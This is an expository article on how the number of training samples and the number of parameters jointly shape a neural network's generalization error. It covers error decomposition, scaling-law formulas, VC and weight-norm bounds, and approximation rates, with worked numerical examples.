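# Training Samples versus Parameters: How the Two Jointly Set a Neural Network's Generalization Error

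## What is being traded: samples, parameters and error on new data

A neural network's generalization error is its expected error on examples it was not trained on. This error depends heavily on the number of training samples, n, and the number of parameters, N, which are the values in the network that training adjusts. Increasing either usually lowers the error, but only up to a limit set by the other. A network with few parameters cannot represent a complicated rule however many samples it trains on, and a handful of samples cannot determine the parameters of a large network. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose how to divide it between samples and parameters, and the best balance depends on the task, the shape of the network and the measure of error.

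### A small network and its parameter count

For example, a network might predict the crushing strength of a batch of concrete from ten numbers, such as the amounts of cement and water and the age of the batch. If the training set holds 1,000 batches with measured strengths, the number of samples, n, is 1,000. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a number called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. The last unit skips the nonlinear function and outputs the predicted strength. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

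In a fully connected layer every unit receives every output of the layer before. A unit with k incoming numbers has k weights and one bias, so a layer of m such units has (k + 1) × m parameters. Two very different shapes can then cost exactly the same:

| Part of the network | Wide and shallow: one hidden layer of 65 units | Narrow and deep: seven hidden layers of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 11 × 65 = 715 | 11 × 10 = 110 |
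| Between hidden layers | none | 6 × (11 × 10) = 660 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 66 × 1 = 66 | 11 × 1 = 11 |
| Total N | 781 | 781 |

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the general count for a network with d inputs, one output, L ≥ 2 layers of weights and the same width W in every hidden layer:

$$N = (L-2)W^2 + LW + Wd + 1$$

The wide network has L = 2 and the deep one L = 8. The squared width term in the parameter count matters once there is more than one hidden layer, so doubling the width takes the wide network from 781 parameters to 1,561 and the deep one to 2,761.

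Parameters can also be concentrated in one layer. In *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) trained an image classifier with about 2.2 million parameters, more than 95 percent of them in a single fully connected layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 512 units. Their experiment also gives a reason not to treat N as a measure of what a task requires. They first trained every parameter on images from five of the ten classes, then froze most of the network and continued training only about 89,000 parameters on all ten. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 99.62 percent, against 99.64 percent when they trained everything throughout; on two harder image sets, accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with full training. The frozen parameters had also been learned from data, so this does not mean that an 89,000-parameter network would have done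 as well.

### Loss, error and gap

A loss function assigns a cost to each prediction, and training minimizes its average.

- Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value.
- Cross-entropy, for networks that output probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.
- Hinge loss, for two-class problems with labels y = +1 or −1 and network output z, is max(0, 1 − yz), which reaches zero once the output is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1.
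- The error rate is the share of cases that the network gets wrong.

A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the error rate, so the error rate provides no useful gradient for training. Developers therefore usually train classifiers on cross-entropy or hinge loss, even when they report the error rate.

The generalization error of a network f is its expected loss on a new case from the same source as the training data, $\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. The training error is the average loss over the n training samples, and the generalization gap is the generalization error minus the training error. Excess error is the generalization error minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach. That lowest value is usually above zero because the inputs don't fully determine the output. For example, two batches of concrete with the same ten input values will still crush at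 slightly different strengths.

Suppose the concrete network has an average squared error of 7 on its training batches and 16 on new ones, and that the best possible predictor would still have an error of 10. The gap is 9 and the excess error is 6. The training error is below the floor of 10 because the network has fitted some of the noise in its 1,000 training batches. Researchers know the floor only in artificial problems, so elsewhere they can measure the gap directly but have to infer the excess error. Papers also use different names for these quantities. Shen and colleagues, for instance, use "generalization error" for differences between training error and expected error, which are gaps in the sense used here.

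### Where the excess error comes from

Statisticians had long split excess error in two, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term for imperfect training. Call the set of all functions that one network shape can compute, under every possible setting of its weights, its family. Four predictors matter: the best possible one, f\*; the best one in the family, f_F; the one in the family with the lowest training error, f_n; and the one that training actually returns, f̃. Then

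$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde f)-\mathcal{L}(f^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_F)-\mathcal{L}(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(f_n)-\mathcal{L}(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\tilde f)-\mathcal{L}(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

The best 781-parameter network might have an error of 12 on new concrete, the one with the lowest training error 15, and the one that training returns 16. If the lowest possible error is 10, the returned network's excess error of 6 consists of 2 for approximation, 3 for estimation and 1 for optimization. The optimization term can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes acts as regularization, which restrains fitting.

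Bottou and Bousquet also set out how each part typically moves. With N standing in for their "size of the family", their summary comes to this:

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimization error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters (N) | falls | rises | no fixed direction | rises |
| More samples (n) | no change | falls | no fixed direction | rises |
| Less exact minimization | no change | no change | rises | falls |

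Estimation error depends on both the number of samples and the number of parameters. Suppose that for every network in the family the training error is within δ of the generalization error. Then the generalization error of f_n is at most its training error plus δ. Its training error is no higher than that of f_F, which is at most the generalization error of f_F plus δ. So the estimation error is at most 2δ. The same factor of two appears in the bound that Jiao and colleagues use, where they call this part "statistical error". More samples reduce δ, while a larger family increases δ because it contains more functions that could match the training data by luck.

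This argument yields only an upper limit, and the cell "more parameters, estimation error rises" is the most contested one in the table. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the classical trade-off suggests learning should be impossible for some architectures used in practice, but the theory does not prove this. Beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which training can just fit every example, estimation error can fall as N grows. Bias and variance are close to approximation and estimation error but not identical to them, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) stresses. Bias compares the best possible predictor with the average of the networks that different training sets would produce, while approximation error compares it with the best network in the family.

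### The 1 percent comparison

To decide whether samples or parameters are worth more, it helps to have a formula for the excess error. The simplest candidate gives each its own power law:

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{n^b}$$

A, B, a and b are positive constants that depend on the task and the type of network. The first term plays the part of approximation error and the second that of estimation error. Raising n by 1 percent shrinks the second term by about b percent, a saving of 0.01 × b·B/n^b. Raising N by 1 percent saves about 0.01 × a·A/N^a. Extra samples therefore help more when

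$$\frac{b\,B}{n^b} > \frac{a\,A}{N^a}$$

A network in that position is data-limited, and when the inequality points the other way it is parameter-limited. Here are some invented constants, A = 1,000 with a = 1, and B = 10 with b = ½:

| Case | N | n | Parameter term | Data term | Saved by 1% more N | Saved by 1% more n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-limited | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
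| Parameter-limited | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.00005 |
| Parameter-limited, though the data term is larger | 12,500 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |

In the data-limited case, doubling the parameters lowers the excess error only from 0.110 to 0.105, while doubling the samples lowers it to about 0.081. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) approximately matches "data limited" with dominant estimation error and "parameter limited" with dominant approximation error. In the last row, doubling the parameters lowers the error more than doubling the samples, even though the network counts as data limited by that definition, because the parameter term has twice the exponent and so shrinks twice as fast in proportion. With these constants, doubling either one lowers the error equally when N = 200√n, which means 20,000 parameters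 for 10,000 samples and 200,000 for a million.

It makes sense to compare equal percentage increases in samples and parameters because the computation needed for a fixed number of passes over the data is roughly proportional to n × N, so 1 percent more of either adds about the same amount of computation. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) showed that reaching a given error takes the least computation when 1 percent more of either would reduce the error equally. If samples cost money to collect, or memory limits the size of the network, the choice also has to account for those constraints.

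The additive formula is an assumption that Rosenfeld and colleagues based on observations from image and language tasks. For a given dataset, enlarging the network lowers the error until it levels off at a value determined by the dataset size. Likewise, for a given network, adding data lowers the error until it levels off at a value determined by the network size. They offered the formula as a good approximation, without claiming it was the true law. Its data term ignores N, although estimation error should depend on both N and the number of samples.

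Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested exactly this on language models. If the two terms were separate, the benefit of extra parameters would be the same at every n. They found that it varied across the whole grid of runs, mostly in the direction of synergy, and that the additive law went wrong by several percent in the corners where data and parameters were most out of balance. Their alternative raises the sum to a power:

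$$\text{excess error} = \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{n^b}\right)^k$$

The fitted k was about 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main grids and 0.77 to 0.90 on two other sets of runs, where k = 1 would be the additive law. The 1 percent comparison keeps its form when k differs from 1, because the power multiplies both savings by the same factor. But the fitted values of A, B, a and b change, so the result for a particular network can change too. The earlier *Predictable Scale* (2025) lets both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with N. Adding parameters then changes the data term as well, so the simple inequality no longer determines whether 1 percent more samples or 1 percent more parameters lowers the error more, though that remains the question under any formula.

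### Unique samples and repeated passes

The n in these formulas counts distinct samples. Training often runs through the same set many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. With the full training set, the network processed 10 million images, but n was still 50,000. Further passes lower the training error, mainly by reducing optimization error, but they add no new evidence about the source of the data.

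For language models, n is the number of unique tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. This is easy to confuse with the number of tokens processed, which is training steps multiplied by tokens per step. Several well-known formulas use tokens processed instead. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes the two counts and notes that the formulas coincide when the dataset is so large that training makes only one pass. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that the standard additive law for language models is based on single-pass runs. Extensions to repeated text count later passes as additional "effective" data, up to a fixed multiple of the unique count.

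### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorems, solvable models, small experiments and large sweeps support different kinds of claims about this exchange. A theorem holds for every data source that meets its conditions, but a worst-case guarantee can be far above the error of real networks. Solvable models simplify the network until its average error has an exact formula, for example by making the output linear in the parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such linearized models reproduce several phenomena of real networks but often overestimate the samples required, because they cannot adapt their internal features to the task. Controlled experiments change n and N separately and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute a drop in error to one or the other, but only for the sizes and settings tried. Rosenfeld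 and colleagues kept the learning rate and similar settings constant at every size, and acknowledged that they had not tested changing them with scale.

Large sweeps cover the sizes that developers care about, and the curves fitted to them can predict the results of runs that have not been done. The curves do not explain why their exponents have the values they do, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict those exponents across realistic settings. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that if a sweep increases the amount of text in fixed proportion to the number of parameters, the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss, and that adding an interaction term to the formula makes this problem worse.

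## Theorems I: how many examples a network of a given size needs in the worst case

The oldest theorems on samples and parameters use only the shape of the network to give the number of samples that keeps training error close to generalization error for every network in a family. Theorists call them worst-case results because they hold for every data source, including the least favourable one.

### Counting the labellings a network can produce

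Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, + and −. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs. If changing the weights lets the network produce all of them, the network shatters that set of inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the network can shatter.

A single threshold unit with one input outputs + on one side of a cut-off and − on the other. It can label two points in all four ways, but it cannot give three points on a line the labels +, −, +. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, equal to its number of parameters (one weight and one bias). A threshold unit with k inputs has VC dimension k + 1, also equal to its number of parameters.

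The VC dimension relates n to N. When n is at most the VC dimension, there are sets of n inputs on which the network can fit any labels, so a perfect fit on those sets is no evidence that it will do well on new cases. When n is far above the VC dimension, the network can fit only a tiny share of the possible labellings, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extended the count from one threshold unit to a whole network. They went through the units in order, bounded the number of ways each could split the n inputs given the outputs of the units before it, and multiplied these bounds together. A network with N parameters in U units can produce at most (eUn/N)^N labellings, where e ≈ 2.718. For a fixed network this bound grows only as a power of n, while the total number of possible labellings, 2ⁿ, grows exponentially.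 For example, a network with 99 inputs, 99 hidden units and one output unit has 10,000 parameters. On a million inputs it can produce at most about 2^147,000 of the 2^1,000,000 possible labellings. The same bound implies that its VC dimension is below about 162,000.

### Ten samples per weight

From this Baum and Haussler derived a sufficient number of samples. Let ε be the error rate that the user will accept on new cases, and suppose that training finds weights with an error rate of at most ε/2 on the training set. If

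$$n \ge \frac{32N}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{32U}{\epsilon}$$

then the error rate on new cases is almost certainly at most ε. For the 10,000-parameter network and ε = 10 percent, the formula gives about 33 million samples. Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate and did not know whether the logarithm was necessary. Without them the formula is N/ε, or 100,000 samples, which is ten per weight. The engineer Widrow had already suggested that rule of thumb, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice.

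They also proved a lower limit for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. For any training method that uses fewer than about N/(32ε) samples, there is a source of data that some setting of the weights would classify perfectly, but on which the method has at least a 1 percent chance of returning a network with an error rate above ε. For the example network this limit is about 3,000 samples, so the theorems place the worst-case requirement between 3,000 and 33 million. The figure of 100,000 is an informed guess within that range. Apart from the logarithm in the upper limit, though, both limits are proportional to N, so in the worst case 1 percent more parameters require about 1 percent more samples.

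If training sets most weights to zero, the N in front of this bound can be replaced by the number of nonzero weights, and the original network size enters only through the logarithm. The 1/ε factor depends on a training error close to zero. When the training error is larger, the standard VC bound on the generalization gap shrinks only as the square root of (VC dimension)/n, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

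Turmon and Fine (1994), in *Sample Size Requirements for Feedforward Neural Networks*, wrote that existing estimates of how many examples a network needs were orders of magnitude higher than practice indicated.

### What depth adds to the count

Baum and Haussler's upper bound has no term for depth, because their units output only two values. A ReLU unit passes on a continuous number, which can carry much more information to the next layer. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that the largest VC dimension of a network with N parameters and L layers of such units satisfies

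$$c\,NL\log(N/L) \;\le\; \text{VC dimension} \;\le\; C\,NL\log N$$

for some constants c and C. For threshold units the corresponding expression is N log N, whatever the depth.

The lower bound comes from a hand-built network that stores the labels of many inputs as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the right weight, and the later layers read its digits a block at a time until they reach the input's label. More layers can read more digits, so each weight can hold more labels, which accounts for the extra capacity. The network is in effect a lookup table, and it needs very precise weights.

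Their upper bound also depends on which layers the parameters are in. Each weight counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so a weight in the first of L layers counts L times and one in the last layer counts once. Of the two 781-parameter concrete networks from the previous section, the wide one has 715 parameters in its first layer and 66 in its second, which gives 2 × 715 + 66 = 1,496. The deep one, with eight layers, gives 3,861. Apart from logarithms, the upper bound on the deep network's VC dimension is therefore 2.6 times as high, as is the number of samples the theory requires for the same guarantee.

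At equal N, then, a deeper network has more capacity and a weaker worst-case guarantee. It will not necessarily make more errors on ordinary data, where labels rarely resemble the contents of a lookup table. Depth can also reduce approximation error, because some functions that a deep ReLU network computes with few units require exponentially many units in a much shallower network. Only experiments can show which effect is larger on a given task.

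### Weight size instead of weight count

By the mid-1990s, networks often performed well when trained on considerably fewer samples than they had weights, which the VC bounds could not explain. In 1996, Bartlett proposed a two-part explanation in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*.

The VC bounds depend only on whether the output has the right sign. Training on squared error also pushes the output away from zero, towards +1 or −1. If the average squared error on the training set is 0.01, at most 4 percent of the examples can have the wrong sign or an output smaller than 0.5 in size. Bartlett therefore counted an example as fitted only if the output was on the right side of zero by some margin.

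The other part makes a matching change, replacing the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that a network can label in every way with each output at least a fixed margin from the dividing line. Small weights limit how much the output can differ between similar inputs, so capping the weights keeps this dimension finite even for a two-layer network with unlimited hidden units, whose VC dimension is infinite.

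Leaving out logarithmic factors, Bartlett's result for classification is

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples not fitted by the margin} \;+\; (cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

- **n** is the number of samples. Four times as many halve the second term.
- **d** is the number of inputs. It hardly matters: going from 100 inputs to 10,000 multiplies the term by 1.4.
- **A** is the cap on the sum of the absolute values of the weights entering any one unit, and c is a constant.
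- **L** is the number of layers, and it sets the power to which cA is raised: 3 for two layers, 6 for three and 36 for eight. Doubling A multiplies the term by 8 in a two-layer network and by 64 in a three-layer one.

N does not appear in the bound, so a wider layer requires no more samples as long as A stays the same. This directly contradicts the ten-per-weight rule for networks with small weights and a good fit. The result also gave a reason to use weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

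The formula is no better than the VC bounds for choosing n. With c = 1, A = 10, three layers and 100 inputs, the second term stays above 1 until n reaches several trillion. The formula also grows far faster with depth than the VC dimension does. Bartlett's proof covers sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, but not ReLU units.

### Networks that fit noise

Two decades later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks trained in practice have the capacity these theorems describe. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks on them with the usual settings. The table gives the results without weight decay or image cropping. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy.

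| Network | N | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

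Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

Any bound that depends only on N, L and n gives the same value for true labels as for random ones. To hold for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points, so it cannot explain why Inception's gap on true labels was only 14. Zhang and colleagues made the same point about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random + and − labels and must be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Under the ten-per-weight rule, Inception would have needed some 16 million images. The test errors in the table also do not follow network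 size, since the largest network has more than three times the test error of Inception.

They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d, so this capacity doesn't require a deep network or many parameters. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, sets one hidden unit's threshold just below each projected input, and solves for the output weights one after another. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

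The random labels are evidence against one way of rescuing the counting argument, which is to suppose that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the family, whatever its full size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a part could not match random labels, so the training error would have been high, but it was close to zero. Training may still find simple functions when the labels are regular and complicated ones when they are not, but a bound based on this has to take the data or the trained weights into account.

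Bartlett's bound does depend on the trained weights, since A could be larger after training on noise. Zhang and colleagues doubted that weight size was enough to explain generalization. They pointed out that his result does not cover ReLU networks and that later versions for other measures of weight size did not seem to explain their results either. They also gave a counterexample from a simpler linear method on handwritten digits. Among all exact fits to the training data, the one with the smallest weights had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 percent. After preprocessing, the norm rose to 390, but the error fell to 0.6 percent.

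### Newer bounds and measured errors

Recent work has mostly kept Bartlett's approach of capping the weights, and has asked how quickly error falls with n. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, proved a lower limit for ReLU networks. They assumed that the true rule is itself a network with capped weights and that the observations contain noise. Then, for any training method, there is a rule of this kind for which the expected squared excess error is at least

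$$\text{constant}\times V\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}, \qquad V=\left(\frac{v}{L}\right)^{L}$$

where v caps the total size of the weights after the first layer and L here counts hidden layers. Reducing the squared error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many samples, where ordinary linear regression needs ten times as many. The rate matches an upper bound that Taheri, Xie and Lederer had proved in 2021, in which N enters only as √(log N). Going from 10,000 parameters to 100 million would raise that bound by a factor of about 1.4.

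The proof of the lower limit uses networks in which the number of active units grows with √n, and it needs at least ten inputs for each active unit. With a fixed number of inputs d, the proof therefore no longer applies once n is much larger than d². Stricter assumptions about the weights and outputs can also give the faster 1/n rate.

Golestaneh and colleagues then measured test error at many values of n on three image datasets and one of California house prices. A curve of the form c + α/√n fitted better than c + β/n in every case. This is only weak support for the theorem, because they compared only these two curves and did not estimate the exponent, so a slower rate such as n^(−0.3) might have fitted better. The constant c also includes any error that does not depend on n.

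Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, gave bounds whose constants can be computed before training, so the bounds can be compared directly with measured gaps. They simulated a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units at sample sizes from 250 to 5,000. The measured gap fell as n^(−0.51) when they trained only the first layer and as n^(−0.54) when they trained both, close to the predicted n^(−0.5). With 1,000 samples, the gap was about 0.009 on their fitted lines in both cases. Their formula with the same settings gives about 0.9 for the network with one trained layer, 100 times larger, and about 30,000 for the fully trained one. They acknowledge that the constants can be quite large, and they plot the bound and the measured gap on separate scales.

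The agreement on the rate is also less informative than it looks, because the theorem behind it assumes that the n samples are independent of the training data. The average loss of any fixed predictor on n fresh samples approaches its true value at the rate 1/√n, so the theorem describes how precisely a test set measures loss more than how much extra training data helps. Without the independence assumption, Nguwi and Privault could prove only a rate of n^(−1/(d + number of outputs)). For their network that is n^(−1/101), so halving the bound would take 2^101 times as many samples.

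*Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest match between a bound and a measured error. The bound does not depend on width or depth, and it applies when n is no larger than the input dimension. Bapu, Chen and colleagues built a network by hand that fits such a training set exactly. Its first layer in effect performs a linear regression, and the remaining layers pass the result along. The test error is then at most the average, over the test cases, of the squared distance to the nearest training example, where the distance combines the difference in first-layer output with the difference in label.

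With 20 to 200 handwritten digits as training data, the bound for the hand-built network was on average 1.22 times the measured error. For networks that Bapu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way from random starting weights, it was 34.5 times. Neither bound is a prediction, because the formula uses the test cases and their labels. Developers therefore cannot use it to decide in advance how many samples to collect, and once they have the labeled test cases they can measure the error directly.

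## Theorems II: the best network size for a given amount of data

The theorems so far give the number of samples a given network needs. Developers more often have a fixed set of samples and must choose the network size N. Counting labellings deals only with estimation error, but the best N also depends on approximation error. Approximation error depends on the target, the function that gives the best possible prediction for each input, so a theorem about the best N has to assume something about the target. The most common assumption is that the target is smooth, meaning that it has s derivatives of limited size in its d inputs.

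### Balancing approximation against estimation

If each of the d inputs runs from 0 to 1 and each range is cut into k equal parts, there are k^d cells. Because each cell is 1/k wide, a polynomial can approximate the target within it with an error of at most a constant times (1/k)^s. Each polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients, so N is proportional to k^d and k to N^(1/d). The squared approximation error is therefore about N^(−2s/d). Yang and Zhou (2023) proved in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* that ReLU networks with one hidden layer reach the same rate if s is below (d + 3)/2.

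For the estimation error, take the simplest case, in which the output is linear in the parameters and the noise has variance 1. Fitting N parameters to a much larger number of samples n adds about N/n to the squared error, or 1/n for each parameter. For networks of fixed depth, the theorems give an upper limit of the same form with extra logarithms. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{excess error} \approx N^{-2s/d} + \frac{N}{n}$$

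The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. They are equal when N^(1+2s/d) = n, which gives the best size and the error at that size:

$$N^* = n^{d/(2s+d)}, \qquad \text{excess error} \approx n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Minimizing the sum exactly changes only the constants. For a target with two derivatives and four inputs, N^(−2s/d) is 1/N, and N\* is the square root of n. With a million samples and all constants equal to 1, the best network has 1,000 parameters. The table shows what happens when the developer then adds samples, parameters, or both.

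| Change | N | n | Approximation, 1/N | Estimation, N/n | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Four times the data | 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |
| Four times the parameters | 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.00425 |
| Four times the data, twice the parameters | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Adding only data lowers the error, but not below 0.001 unless the network grows too. Adding only parameters more than doubles the error, whereas in the opening section's additive formula the data term does not depend on N and extra parameters never raise the error. Here, once N exceeds the square root of n/2, about 707, a 1 percent increase in samples lowers the error more than a 1 percent increase in parameters. The network is parameter-limited below 707 and data-limited above it, and beyond 1,000 any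 extra parameters raise the error.

The number of inputs has a large effect on these figures. Keeping two derivatives, a million samples and constants of 1:

| Inputs, d | Best N | Excess error | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0002 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 10 | 19,300 | 0.039 | 11 |
| 100 | 588,000 | 1.2 | 67 million |

With many inputs, the best N is almost proportional to n, but the error falls very slowly as n grows. Statisticians call this slow rate the curse of dimensionality. A better network cannot remove it, because Charles Stone showed in 1982 that n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is the minimax rate for smooth targets, meaning that for any method there is some target with s derivatives on which the method's error falls no faster. A faster rate requires a stronger assumption about the target.

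### Barron's rate for shallow networks

One such assumption limits how much the target oscillates. A Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves. The number C_f adds up the sizes of those waves, each multiplied by its frequency, so a target made of slow waves has a small C_f. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer of m sigmoidal units, whose output levels off at both ends. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, some network of this kind has

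$$\text{squared approximation error} \le \frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}$$

Doubling the number of units halves the bound, regardless of the number of inputs. The proof represents the target as an average over infinitely many units. Averaging m of these units, drawn at random, leaves a squared error of about 1/m whether there are 3 inputs or 300, much as an opinion poll's precision depends on the size of the sample and not the size of the country.

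This works because training can adjust the weights inside each unit. Barron also considered methods that fix m functions in advance and fit only their coefficients, as polynomial and spline methods do. Their worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than (1/m)^(2/d). With d = 100 inputs, halving this bound takes 2^50 times as many functions. The number of different waves with the same frequency grows exponentially with d, and a fixed set that omits any of them fits some targets badly. A network can instead adjust its units to match the waves that the target contains.

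A year later, Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the estimation error. Up to constants, the bound is

$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \frac{C_f^2}{m} + \frac{md}{n}\log n$$

A network with m units has (d + 2)m + 1 parameters, so the second term is again roughly N/n, times a logarithmic factor. The best number of units is about C_f·√(n/(d log n)), which gives an excess error of order C_f·√((d/n) log n). Apart from the logarithm, this error falls as 1/√n for every d.

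With a million samples, C_f = 1 and constants of 1, the best network for 4 inputs has 135 units and 811 parameters, and the bound is 0.015. For 100 inputs it has 27 units and 2,755 parameters, and the bound is 0.074. The smoothness formula with two derivatives gave 0.002 for 4 inputs and 1.2 for 100, so Barron's assumption makes a large difference only when there are many inputs.

The error can still depend on the dimension d through C_f. Barron pointed out that C_f is exponentially large in d for many functions that depend only on the distance from the origin and for many products of one-variable functions. For other families it grows only in proportion to d or its square root. C_f is guaranteed to be finite if the target has a little more than 1 + d/2 derivatives, which means more than 51 for a target with 100 inputs. Under the smoothness formula, a target with d/2 derivatives already has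 an error that falls as 1/√n. Even then, the fixed-function methods would need exponentially many parameters, which a network with adjustable units avoids.

### Targets built from simple parts

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, assumed instead that the target is a composition of several functions, each with components that depend on only a few variables. For instance, the strength of concrete might be a function of two quantities, the ratio of water to cement and some function of age. The rate then depends on t, the number of variables that a single component uses, rather than on d. A function with smoothness β contributes a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+t)) if the later functions are not too rough, and the slowest of these rates, φ, is the rate for the whole target.

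The theorem applies to deep ReLU networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1. If the depth is of order log n, every hidden layer has at least about nφ units, and about nφ·log n of the parameters are nonzero, then the excess error is at most a constant times φ·log³ n. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that, in the main cases, no method can get the excess error below a constant times φ, and he thought the logarithms were probably an artifact of the proof.

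If a target function combines 100 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and each combining function has two derivatives, then t = 2 and φ = n^(−2/3). At a million samples, φ is 0.0001, whereas smoothness alone gives about 0.6. The theorem prescribes about 1,400 nonzero parameters. But the logarithms multiply φ by about 2,600, so with constants of 1 the upper bound on the error is 0.26 and the lower bound is 0.0001. The theorem explains how deep networks could escape the curse of dimensionality, but it does not give a useful estimate of the error at this sample size.

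In this theorem a network may have far more parameters than samples as long as most of them are zero. The hidden layers can be a million units wide, so that two neighbouring layers have a trillion possible connections between them. The estimation term is about

$$\frac{a \log\left(n\,(a+1)^L\,d\right)}{n}$$

where a is the number of nonzero, or active, parameters and L the number of hidden layers. The widths of the hidden layers do not appear. Active parameters take the place of N in the balance, and their best number is far below n, while the number of potential parameters has no upper limit. Schmidt-Hieber had in mind networks such as AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters that its developers trained on 1.2 million images.

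The theorem's method searches all networks with the prescribed number of active parameters for the one with the lowest training error. Ordinary training does not do this, and it leaves most weights small but not zero. Schmidt-Hieber left the analysis of weight decay, which is closer to practice, for later work. In 2021, Kohler and Langer obtained comparable rates for compositional targets without requiring any weights to be zero, so sparsity is not necessary for such rates.

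The result also extends Barron's comparison with older methods. For a target of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness β, the deep network's error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The error of wavelet methods, which build a function from fixed short waves, falls no faster than n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

### Dividing the parameters between depth and width

The balance so far has treated N as one number, but depth and width contribute to it differently. For a target with s derivatives, ReLU networks of width W and depth L can reach an approximation error of about (WL)^(−2s/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Lai, Sun and Wang, 2026) collects a series of results of this form. Width and depth affect this error equally, but increasing width adds more parameters than increasing depth by the same factor, because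 N is about W²L. Since (WL)² is therefore about NL, the squared approximation error is about (NL)^(−2s/d). This is the classical N^(−2s/d) when the number of layers is fixed, and the much smaller N^(−4s/d) when the width is fixed and all additional parameters go into depth.

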